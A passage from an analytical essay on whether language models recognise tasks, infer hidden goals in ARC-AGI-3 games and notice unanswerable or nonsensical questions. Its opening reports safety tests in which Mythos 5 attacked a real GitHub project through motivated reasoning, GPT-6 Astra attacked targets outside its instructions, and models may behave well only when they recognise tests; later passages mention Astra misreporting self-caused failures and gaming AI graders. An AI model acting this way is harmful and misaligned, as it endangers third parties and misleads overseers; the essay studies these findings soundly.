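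The question about Ginsburg's dissent required this comparison, which shows that Mythos 5 had the relevant knowledge, or could at least produce it on request. It is less clear what Mythos 5 thought while attacking. In its written reasoning, it often described the maintainer as simulated, for bad reasons. For instance, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants have these files too. As in the coin-toss example, a label that is equally probable under two tasks should not change their probabilities.

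Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument like this one. Every one they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the attack to continue. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is not a good explanation. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it is caused by training that rewards finishing tasks, though they had no access to the details of that training. In many runs the models attacked without mentioning the possibility of real harm. Such reasoning appeared in only 11 to 57% of attacks, depending on the model.

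Anthropic ran its own replays and got somewhat different results. Infobae reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% when researchers had first edited its notes to warn that its actions could harm real people. Once an attack was under way, it stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when they inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic calls this "momentum". The model seemed to infer from its own progress notes that someone had already approved the plan. AISI made its edits when Mythos 5 was about to submit the code, which may be why they had so little effect. A model's grasp of its situation can therefore change what it does, but much more easily before it has a plan than after. Models also differ widely. In the replays described in Kumari's report, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*,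 three other models started the attack from the same point in the transcript in between 0 and 13% of runs.

A second AISI experiment placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 8% or fewer. In 89% of runs, Astra correctly reasoned that the results it received were fabricated. It still attacked targets outside its instructions, though it might have behaved differently if it had believed the results were real. Anthropic's newer models rarely or never attacked, but they were much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their conduct. They may have become better behaved, or they may only have become better at recognising tests.

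### When nobody asks

Networks with a fixed architecture can learn to identify tasks. More varied training makes them better at it, and so does size, at least for telling tests from real use. Premise 4 is wrong if it denies this, but it could still be right about frame revision, because choosing the best of several tasks is different from recognizing that none of them fits. In Xie's formula, the probabilities of the tasks always add up to 1, so evidence can move probability from one task to another, as it did when 9 heads ruled out task B, but it can't rule out all of them.

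This does not prove that such a network could never revise a frame, because "point out that the question is mistaken" can be one of the tasks on its list. People often correct each other's questions online, so a language model has been trained on thousands of examples and may identify a question with a false premise the same way it identifies a request for a capital city. Mistakes unlike any that people have pointed out before would be harder. Varied training helps with unfamiliar regression rules, but these experiments don't show whether it also helps with unfamiliar mistakes, because the examples they supplied were never mistaken.

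Studies of test recognition also show little about how often a model will raise a doubt by itself, because nearly all of them ask the model whether a transcript is a test, and so reveal which distinction matters. Models do sometimes raise the matter unprompted. Li and colleagues recall that Claude 3 Opus, searching a long text for one odd sentence, remarked that someone might have put it there as a joke or to see if it was paying attention. But in AISI's 100 exercises, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers mentioned such a test.

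## Can a model work out a task that nobody has stated?

Goal inference is hard to test in a language model because any instructions reveal part of the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, addressed this by building ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games with no stated rules or objective. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a model learns from its prompt only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, so it has to work out what winning involves.

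Each game appears on a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo key, and in some games can click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", which might have revealed the goal. A game has several levels, starting with an easy one, and a level ends when the player meets its hidden winning condition.

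### One game, move by move

The games have four-character names that give nothing away. In cd82, the screen shows a container, some paint and a pattern in the top left corner. A player might get through a level like this:

1. Press each key to see what happens. Key 3 turns the container.
2. Key 5 dips it in the paint, and one side gets a new colour.
3. Turn it and dip again. A different side changes, so the container's position decides where the colour goes.
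4. Consider the pattern in the corner. It could be a decoration or a map, but the player can now make patterns like it, so it is probably a target.
5. Turn and dip until the two patterns match. If the level ends, the guess was right.

Most of this is experimenting with the controls. The player infers the goal when they decide that the pattern in the corner is something to copy.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that key 3 turned the container, and by its sixth had observed key 5 applying the paint. It never used the two keys together to copy the pattern, and it scored 0%. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, eight of the 11 members of the public who tried the game finished all six levels at the first attempt.

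### What a score means

The score for a level depends on how many actions the model takes compared with a human baseline. If the baseline is h actions and the model takes a actions, it scores (h/a)², capped at 1.15. For example, if the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 100 scores (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%, and one that takes 20 scores 25%. Only actions in the game count, so the time a model spends thinking between them doesn't affect its score.

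Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the total and the last for 5/15. At the human pace, a model that finishes only the first level gets 6.7% for the game, and one that finishes only the first three gets 40%.

To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The 1% example can't occur on the official leaderboard because the run would end after 50 actions. A model that finished on its 50th action would score 4%.

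A low or modest score doesn't show whether a model inferred the goal. A model that inferred every goal but took three times as many actions as the baseline would score only 11%. The winner of a 2025 preview contest scored 12.58% with a small network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen, a method ARC Prize describes as exploring as widely as possible in the hope of winning by chance.

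ARC Prize has also changed the baseline. The Decoder reported in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* that the baseline at the launch in March 2026 was the second-best of ten first-time players. In April, ARC Prize replaced this with the median player on each level, because luck had affected the old baseline. On at least one level, an early choice could rule out the shortest solution however well somebody played afterwards. At the same time, ARC Prize raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level wouldn't spoil an otherwise excellent game.

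ARC Prize estimates that these changes added about half a percentage point to the scores of both people and models. They may add more to the score of a model that finishes most levels, which no model did in April. But the scores since then are far too high for a change of baseline to explain.

The human standard is also easy to misread. ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, by which it means at least two people finished each one. Its records for the 25 public games list 342 attempts and 145 complete solutions, a success rate of 42%. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim in The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%. The baseline for each level is the median among people who completed it, so a model that scores 100% has done better than a typical member of the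 public.

### From below 1% to 99.9%

Scores rose very quickly during 2026. These are ARC Prize's results on its semi-private games, which it doesn't publish:

| When tested | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
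| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The provider's harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and summarises old material when the conversation gets too long.

When its private reasoning was preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games the models could solve. It now finds that a model that understands a game generally plays it about as efficiently as a person.

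With the provider's harness, Astra scored 96.7% even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none". With the standard harness, it scored 35.2% at that setting and 62.7% at the maximum.

The best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Anyone who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, as Chollet does, has to decide which resources to count. Counting only moves favours a system that can do a lot of computation between moves.

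### What the replays show

ARC Prize examined 160 earlier replays of games played by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 to find out where the models went wrong. Its staff wrote a winning strategy for each game, had AI coding agents compare it with the model's written reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. They identified three common failures but published no counts, so we can't tell how often each one occurred.

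The most common failure was noticing what an action did without seeing what it was for, as Opus 4.7 did with the paint. In a game called cn04, Opus 4.7 worked out by its 23rd move that it should rotate a shape and then place it. But it then pursued the wrong aim, trying to make whole shapes overlap, and by its 60th move it was treating a change in the top row as progress.

Models also misidentified the games as familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. According to ARC Prize, the player in ls20 moves around a map with a symbol and must transform the symbol until it matches another object. GPT-5.5 misidentified the game as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. As in the coin-toss example, a familiar but wrong explanation took the place of the right one.

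Sometimes a model won a level without understanding why. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. That success made it more likely to fail the second level, where the player had to push shapes into matching outlines. Opus 4.7 kept clicking on the outlines to fill them and never recovered.

When the two models failed, Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory quickly and act on it even when it was wrong, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but didn't commit to it. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect, then went back to guessing that the game was Tetris or Tower of Hanoi.

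Some of these failures lasted into June. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sees objects and systems where its predecessor saw pictures, and that it completes early levels but still commits to a wrong sub-goal.

The July and September replays look different. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before. Opus 5 also worked out equations for reflections. For each game, Astra invented a shorthand to record the lengths of moving parts, the position of every control and the next steps of its plan. Opus 4.7 lacked something close to this in cd82, where it had worked out what the keys did but had no plan that used them.

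ARC Prize's account of Astra is mostly about how it succeeded, so we can't tell from it whether the old mistakes explain the 37 points Astra lost with the standard harness. I think lost memory is the more likely explanation, because Astra solved nearly everything in the same set of games once it could keep its reasoning.

### How much of the rise is memory?

In July, OpenAI objected that the standard harness had made its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, look much worse than it was. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. The model could therefore see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them.

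OpenAI then kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped material with summaries, as it does in its own products. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two figures come from different games. The public games are easier, and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the unpublished ones with the standard harness.

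Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model run code to search its own history. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. The Decoder described the first game as known and the second as unknown, and ARC Prize concluded that a specially engineered harness doesn't help with unfamiliar games.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. ARC Prize itself says the researchers built their harnesses around three other games (ls20, ft09 and vc33) and had no access to the rest of the public set. Unless they had seen the variant of tr87 some other way, their harness carried over to one new game. People also finished bp35 much less often than tr87, in two of 14 attempts compared with six of 12. The tr87 result does show that Opus 4.6 could read the grid well enough to win, so poor perception didn't cause its 0%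 without the harness.

Chollet replied to OpenAI that a harness made for ARC-AGI-3, or containing knowledge of its format, is still not allowed. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, even if they make companies' results harder to compare, provided that everyone reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both the standard harness and the provider's.

This seems the right place to draw the line for goal inference. If a programmer writes "look for a pattern to copy" into the harness, the programmer has inferred the goal. Keeping a model's earlier thoughts gives no such hint, so the model still has to infer the goal itself, whether or not the memory counts as a new component. Astra scored 62.7% even without its earlier thoughts being kept.

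### Did the models practise?

Training could also explain the rise. The Decoder points out in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* that Opus 5 was the first Claude model Anthropic developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles and rewarded exploration and self-correction, although there is no direct evidence that it did.

ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with earlier versions of its test. While solving one of those puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. These are the colours ARC puzzles use for those numbers, but the prompt gave only numbers and didn't mention ARC. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones. This protects against memorising the 25 public games, but less well against practising on thousands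 of invented ones.

*Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how far the gains extend. In its puzzles, a model must draw a valid path across a grid from a start to a finish, but the rules for a valid path are hidden. If a path breaks a rule, the game rejects it and highlights the offending cells. Each of 18 models played 17 unpublished games five times, with 20 levels per game. The best model, Claude Fable 5, completed 24% of the levels.

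The improvement between models was smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose twentyfold, from 1.5% to 30.2%. A similar score on Witness, covering the first five levels of each game, rose by a third, from 22.8 to 30.6, though the number of levels completed doubled. Astra scored twice as much as Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, but slightly less on Witness, at 27.6. It finished more whole games on Witness, ten out of 85 compared with two for Opus 5.

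Ning's early results in July had suggested one reason. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this was consistent with training on data from the genre. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that a single bad game could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5's gains on Witness were real and fairly broad, but much smaller.

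The harness explains part of the difference. Witness normally gives the model a text description of the board and keeps a list of the rules the model has proposed. When Ning and colleagues removed this help and used a bare set-up like that of ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 scored 11.3 and Opus 4.8 scored 3.3. The newer model's score went from a third higher than the older model's to more than three times as high. Some of the leap on ARC-AGI-3 may therefore come from improvements in reading raw grids and keeping track of events, rather than in inferring goals.

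Ning and colleagues also measured how much the models lose by having to find the rules. On eight public games, they compared runs with and without a written statement of the rules:

| Model | Rules hidden | Rules given |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 97.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 10.1 |

General advice of the same length helped the two leading models by only about four or five points. This is good evidence for premise 3, that performing well inside a frame and finding the frame are different abilities. Opus 5 and Astra play almost perfectly when told the rules and much less well otherwise. Even without the rules, however, Opus 5 cleared all five levels in 30 of 40 runs, and Astra did so in 25.

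The same researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, on 22 other games with hidden rules. Its score on the unpublished games rose from 2.1 to 5.4, and it improved by an average of 4.1 points on four outside tests of reasoning, such as breaking ciphers. An even smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, learned nothing useful from the same training. The gains are modest, but they required no change to the architecture and extended to rules the model had not practised.

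Witness is only indirect evidence about goal inference, because Ning and colleagues tell the model to reach the finish and hide only the conditions for doing so. *DiG-bench* (2026), by Battleday and colleagues, provides more direct evidence. It is a set of 70 games played with strings of text, in which both the rules and the winning condition of each level are hidden. As *Schema* (2026) explains, players have limited lives and steps, so they must choose their experiments carefully. In August, several models routinely solved the easiest games, but the hardest still challenged the best models, even with elaborate harnesses. Each game was solved by at least one person at the first attempt.

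### A hidden goal is still a goal

ARC Prize calls Astra a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not call it AGI, because the games are predictable and their goals closed-ended. OpenAI had complained about the measurement, and Astra's results largely support that complaint. The harness was partly responsible for a score near zero in the spring.

Systems like these can now infer an unstated goal. Astra did so in games it had never seen, usually in fewer moves than the people who completed them. It is less certain that scaling achieved this, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed how they trained these models or whether they changed the architecture. A defender of premise 4 could credit practice on similar games, but practice is additional training data, which counts as scaling in the premise's sense if the architecture stayed the same.

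The goals in these games are also easier to guess than they could be. In ls20, ft09, vc33, cd82 and ka59, the player has to match a pattern, shape or height shown on the screen. A model that starts by looking for something to match will often be right, but it is then partly choosing from familiar goals, as it does when it identifies a familiar task. The unpublished games use a wider range of mechanics, but their goals may not be more varied.

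Every game has exactly one winning condition, which its designer chose, and the player knows from the prompt that there is something to win. The level ends when the player meets the condition, so a wrong guess about the goal soon shows. The visitor in Savage's kitchen gets no such signal. The children may have their coats on because they are leaving for school or because they have just come in, and a quick omelette will seem equally successful in either case until somebody complains. In cd82, copying the pattern is always right, and a player would only lose time by questioning whether it was worth copying.

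## Does a model notice when the question is wrong?

Every ARC-AGI-3 game has a solution, so a player never needs to wonder whether the task makes sense. People who use language models, however, leave out facts, misremember events and ask for the wrong thing. To correct a flawed request, a model has to notice the problem and then act on it. Some problems are much harder to notice than others. Spotting a missing number in a sum is easier than realising, halfway through a research project, that the experiment measures the wrong thing.

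### Questions with no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 language models would hold back from a definite answer to more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one example from the paper, a vet prescribes 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram for a dog, and the owner asks a chatbot how much to give the dog. The question can't be answered because the owner doesn't state the dog's weight.

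Some of these questions have no known answer. Others assume something false, or depend on opinion, recent events or a detail the user left out. For three of the 20 sets, the researchers took standard maths and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. They defined holding back generously, accepting a caveat or a partial answer.

The models almost always declined to answer one set of questions with no known answer, but almost never declined when they should have on MediQ, a set of medical questions. On average, the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters declined about as often as the version with 8 billion. This is the best evidence for premise 4 so far, because a fiftyfold increase in size barely affected an ability that clearly belongs to frame revision.

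Training did affect how often models held back. The developers of Tülu 3, which is built on Llama 3.1, published a copy of the model after each stage of its training. Imitating good answers and learning from people's preferences made it hold back more on most kinds of question, but less when the context lacked a fact. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems, made it hold back less. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. These held back 24% less, on average, than the models their developers had started from, even in maths and science, the subjects they had trained on most. The researchers suspect that rewarding correct answers teaches a model to always answer.

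*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li et al., 2025) precisely defines one kind of unanswerable question. Let P be the facts supplied, Q the question, and F(P, Q) the set of answers that follow logically. A well-posed question has one answer, so |F(P, Q)| = 1. Removing an essential fact leaves P′, for which |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1. For example, if James runs 3 sprints of 60 metres 3 times a week, he runs 540 metres a week. Without the sprint length, the total could be any distance.

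They removed one number from each of 582 school maths problems, checked by hand that nobody could still solve them, and recorded how often models pointed out the gap instead of answering. They also counted tokens, the words and parts of words that a model writes:

| Model | Trained to reason at length | Pointed out the gap | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, number missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
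| Gemini 1.5 | No | 54.5% | 156 | 103 |
| GPT-4o | No | 46.9% | 212 | 202 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | No | 44.0% | 246 | 219 |
| OpenAI o1 | Yes | 55.7% | 348 | 838 |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on DeepSeek R1's answers | Yes | 24.6% | 519 | 2,302 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 16.5% | 1,226 | 3,246 |

Another reasoning model, s1.1-32B, is Qwen2.5-32B with further training. It pointed out only 16% of the gaps, compared with 44% for Qwen2.5-32B. The architecture and number of weights were the same, so they can't explain the drop. OpenAI's o1 did slightly better than any model that doesn't reason at length, so training in reasoning doesn't necessarily have this effect.

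These models often notice that the question is missing something. When Fan's team asked R1 for the value of a and told it nothing about a, it reasoned for several minutes and answered 2. Fan and colleagues report that reasoning models often remark early on that something is missing, then keep rereading the question and guessing what the user meant. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise found doubts in the written reasoning that didn't appear in the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have an internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but don't say when it isn't. Mythos 5 showed a similar mismatch between what it answered when asked and what it did. These models can notice the mistake, which is part of what frame revision requires, but they don't act on it.

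Their persistence makes some sense. Nearly every textbook problem has a solution, so a pupil who writes "this can't be solved" is usually wrong, and so is a model that writes it during training. Fan and colleagues think people are largely immune to missing premises, but I suspect pupils in an exam would be less immune than that.

When Kirichenko and colleagues added a prompt describing the situations in which a model shouldn't answer, both ordinary and reasoning models declined bad questions more often, and good questions only slightly more often. The researchers doubt that this fixes an underlying inability to reason about uncertainty. But a paragraph of instructions can't teach a model to recognise thousands of different gaps, so the models must already have been able to recognise many of them and mostly lacked the tendency to point them out.

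### Questions that make no sense

All those models date from early 2025 or before. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench allows a comparison across later generations. Its questions rest on plausible-sounding nonsense. An example would be how a company should adjust its accounts for the viscosity of its invoices. According to Steel.dev's *Specialized agent benchmark*, three language models judge each response as "clear pushback", "partial challenge" (the model raises a problem but answers as if the question made sense) or "accepted nonsense".

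Before the third quarter of 2025, models from every company accepted nonsense prompts at least half the time, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. Late that year, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and then Claude Opus began pushing back more than 70% of the time. Other companies' models didn't follow at once. *BullshitBench v2*, Gostev's own project page, gives results from May 2026 for the chat version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the original 55 questions, the model clearly pushed back on 8, partly challenged 20 and accepted 27. On a newer set of 100, it clearly pushed back on 34 and partly challenged 39.

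So newer models can do much better, but the improvement isn't automatic. If the ability came from scale alone, we would expect companies with comparably large models to improve at about the same time. Anthropic probably changed something in its training that others hadn't.

*BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, an independent review of 8,000 responses, concluded that the benchmark mixes up detecting nonsense with bluntly refusing to engage with it. A model that says "that isn't a real concept, but perhaps you mean this" may have understood the problem and still lose marks. The critique's main statistic is a correlation above 0.95 between a model's benchmark score and how often it agreed with any one of the top scorers. This is less damaging than it looks, because it would happen on any test where the top scorers get nearly everything right.

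A more serious limitation is that none of the three categories penalises a model for rejecting a sensible question, so a model that called every question nonsense would get full marks. *AbstentionBench* includes answerable questions for this reason, and the models it tested rarely abstained on them.

People accept false premises too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer two, even though they know the story is about Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. The listener recognises a familiar question and answers that one. A language model seems to make the same mistake when it gives advice about a car wash.

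### A car wash 50 metres away

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there.

Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* describes a test by Opper, a company that provides access to many models. The models had to choose between walking and driving and give a reason. In the forum post *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, the tester, felix089, reports that only 11 models chose driving, the correct answer, on the first attempt. Only five of those chose it consistently in ten more attempts. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were never right, so newer models did not always do better, even within one company.

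Opper also put the question to 10,000 people, and only about 70% said to drive, although Wunderlich writes that any human knows the answer instinctively. Some of the others may have skimmed the question or imagined that the car was already at the car wash. The average person still did far better than the average model. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, 22 said walk and 12 said drive.

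*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the mistake to "salience bias". The prompt states the distance but doesn't mention that the car is needed, so the distance mostly determines the answer. In the paper's examples, Gemini and DeepSeek list reasons to walk. In one answer, the model calls the question trickier than it sounds, but gives difficulty walking as the only reason to drive.

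Altering a familiar puzzle can cause the same mistake. In the traditional river puzzle, a farmer needs seven crossings to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. If the boat holds all three, one crossing is enough, but a solver who recognises the puzzle and stops reading will still describe seven. Bedi and colleagues created a similar test by removing the correct option from medical exam questions.

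Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how the distance and the need for the car combine in seven open models. They asked about a car wash at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres, and did the same for a coffee shop. At each distance, d, they calculated

s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

which is positive when the model prefers walking. For the coffee shop, s should fall as the distance grows. For the car wash, it should be negative at every distance, because you can't wash a car that you have left at home.

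The actual pattern was closer to

s(d) for the car wash ≈ s(d) for the coffee shop + δ

where δ is a roughly constant shift that ranged from −2.0 to −10.1 depending on the model. The need for the car made every model more inclined to drive, but distance went on mattering just as it did for coffee. Six of the seven models recommended walking at short range and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

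OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the only model to get the original question right, and the curves suggest that this was partly luck. Even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, it favours walking only weakly, with an s of 0.9, or odds of about 2.5 to 1. Adding a δ of −2.5 gives −1.6, so its answer is to drive.

In the Bayesian account of task identification, a piece of evidence also adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds. Here, the models gave one piece of evidence too little weight. Leaving the car at home makes washing it impossible, so this fact should settle the matter, as the 9 labelled "heads" ruled out task B. The models treated it as one consideration among others. However, the researchers measured each model's preference immediately after the question, without letting it reason first, so the curves describe something like a first impression.

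### Driving to buy a gift card

A model may answer "drive" because it has considered the car or because it treats driving as the safe answer. To tell these apart, Li, Zhang and colleagues propose asking whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that understood the first question should answer "walk" to this one.

They built 100 pairs of this kind, called CORE-100. In one pair, replacing "couch" with "lamp" removes the need for a vehicle. Human raters judged every version, and the researchers kept a scenario only if at least four out of five agreed on what to do. A model's *selectivity* is the probability that it takes the constraint into account when it applies, minus the probability that it acts as if the constraint applied when it doesn't. A model that always says "drive" gets 1 − 1 = 0. These are some of the results, with selectivity calculated before rounding:

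| | Heeded the constraint when it applied | Acted on it when it didn't apply | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

The human figures are somewhat inflated because the same ratings determined which scenarios were kept. Even so, the best models are close to human performance. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but it ranked fourth of the ten models in selectivity because it also applied constraints that weren't there.

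The models still did poorly when something had to be physically present. Their answers accounted for this constraint 73% of the time on average, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of constraint, such as a shop that can't provide a particular service. When the question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, an average of only 46% of the models' answers were to drive.

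DeepSeek R1 was surprisingly more selective here than GPT-5.4, a much newer model, even though R1 pointed out few of the missing numbers in Fan's maths problems. Noticing an unstated requirement and admitting that a question has no answer seem to be fairly separate skills.

Prompting can greatly improve a model's score when the car wash question is the only one tested. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tried six prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20 times each. With the bare question, the model never said to drive. It scored 30% when told about the user's car and where it was parked, 85% when required to set out the situation and the task before recommending an action, and 100% with all the additions combined. So requiring the model to state the task helped more than giving it extra facts.

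A follow-up study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested the same reasoning instructions on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the instructions on their own, the model answered correctly 100 times out of 100. But when they were part of the kind of long prompt that companies use in their products, its score fell to between 0% and 30%.

Neither study asked about gift cards, so a prompt that only made the model favour driving would have appeared to work. Li, Zhang and colleagues checked for this by testing three prompts on four models. The prompts told the model to think step by step, to list the conditions for achieving the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model clearly improved selectivity, and only by 0.04. A further prompt, which told models to imagine that the most obvious resource was missing, reduced R1's selectivity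 from 0.84 to about 0.53 because R1 then inferred constraints too often.

Language models also made this mistake as graders. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 which constraint a scenario was about, it graded as if that constraint applied even in the versions where it didn't, marking 95 of 96 correct answers there as wrong. When they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no mistakes.

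### Deciding what matters

In ordinary conversation, the right reading of a request may depend on everything the user has said before. Futurium's *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a post on a European Commission community site that names GPT-5.6 as its author, describes a user who mentioned that several people had asked whether the user could make videos. The model replied with service packages and prices, although it had access to a long history showing that this user always experimented with a technology before thinking about selling. When the user objected, the model produced a more elaborate business plan.

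The post calls this "default-frame substitution": replacing the reading that the context supports with the most common one. The name also fits the car wash mistake. But the evidence is one anecdote, and a model's explanation of its own error may be just a plausible story.

Epoch AI has run a more systematic test of open-ended work, using tasks from its own office. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October version, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the background information a new employee would get. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch graded the results against the standards it sets for its staff, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

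Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Both did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgment. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It presented these failures, which its own set-up had caused, as a key finding about what the models could do.

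This is the clearest case of missing frame revision among the failures at Epoch. Astra could count the failed runs and write them up competently, but it didn't question its assumption about what they meant. Human researchers make this mistake too, but a colleague would probably query a result in which more than a fifth of the runs returned nothing.

Other failures are harder to classify. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart crammed with information, whereas a staff designer made a clean, simple one. The model may have failed to recognise that a chart should make one point clearly. Or it may have recognised this but lacked the skill to do it, in which case the failure was not one of task recognition.

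Even the leading models failed to meet the standard Epoch applies to its staff. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every task if a person had submitted it. In November, Epoch ran another test on its own work, with six models including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard.

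Those six included the two models at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so leading the benchmarks doesn't guarantee acceptable office work. Premise 3 predicts a gap like this, but a model can also fall short by doing the right task badly.

*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of GPT-6.2 Astra by the blogger thezvi, gives a similar impression. Thezvi writes that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, a weakness the blogger thought models no longer had. The review also describes Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. If training relies on such graders, a model may learn to satisfy the grader's interpretation of the task, much as the models in *AbstentionBench* may have learned that every question has an answer. The review is one person's judgment, although it adds that most feedback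 on Astra has been negative.

Few educated adults could meet Epoch's standard in both graphic design and data-centre research. The models also couldn't ask questions or receive objections, so the test doesn't show how many failures a single comment from a manager would have prevented. Epoch has already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try, though someone at Epoch still decides which chart to ask for.

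## Do the failures cited as structural persist as models improve?

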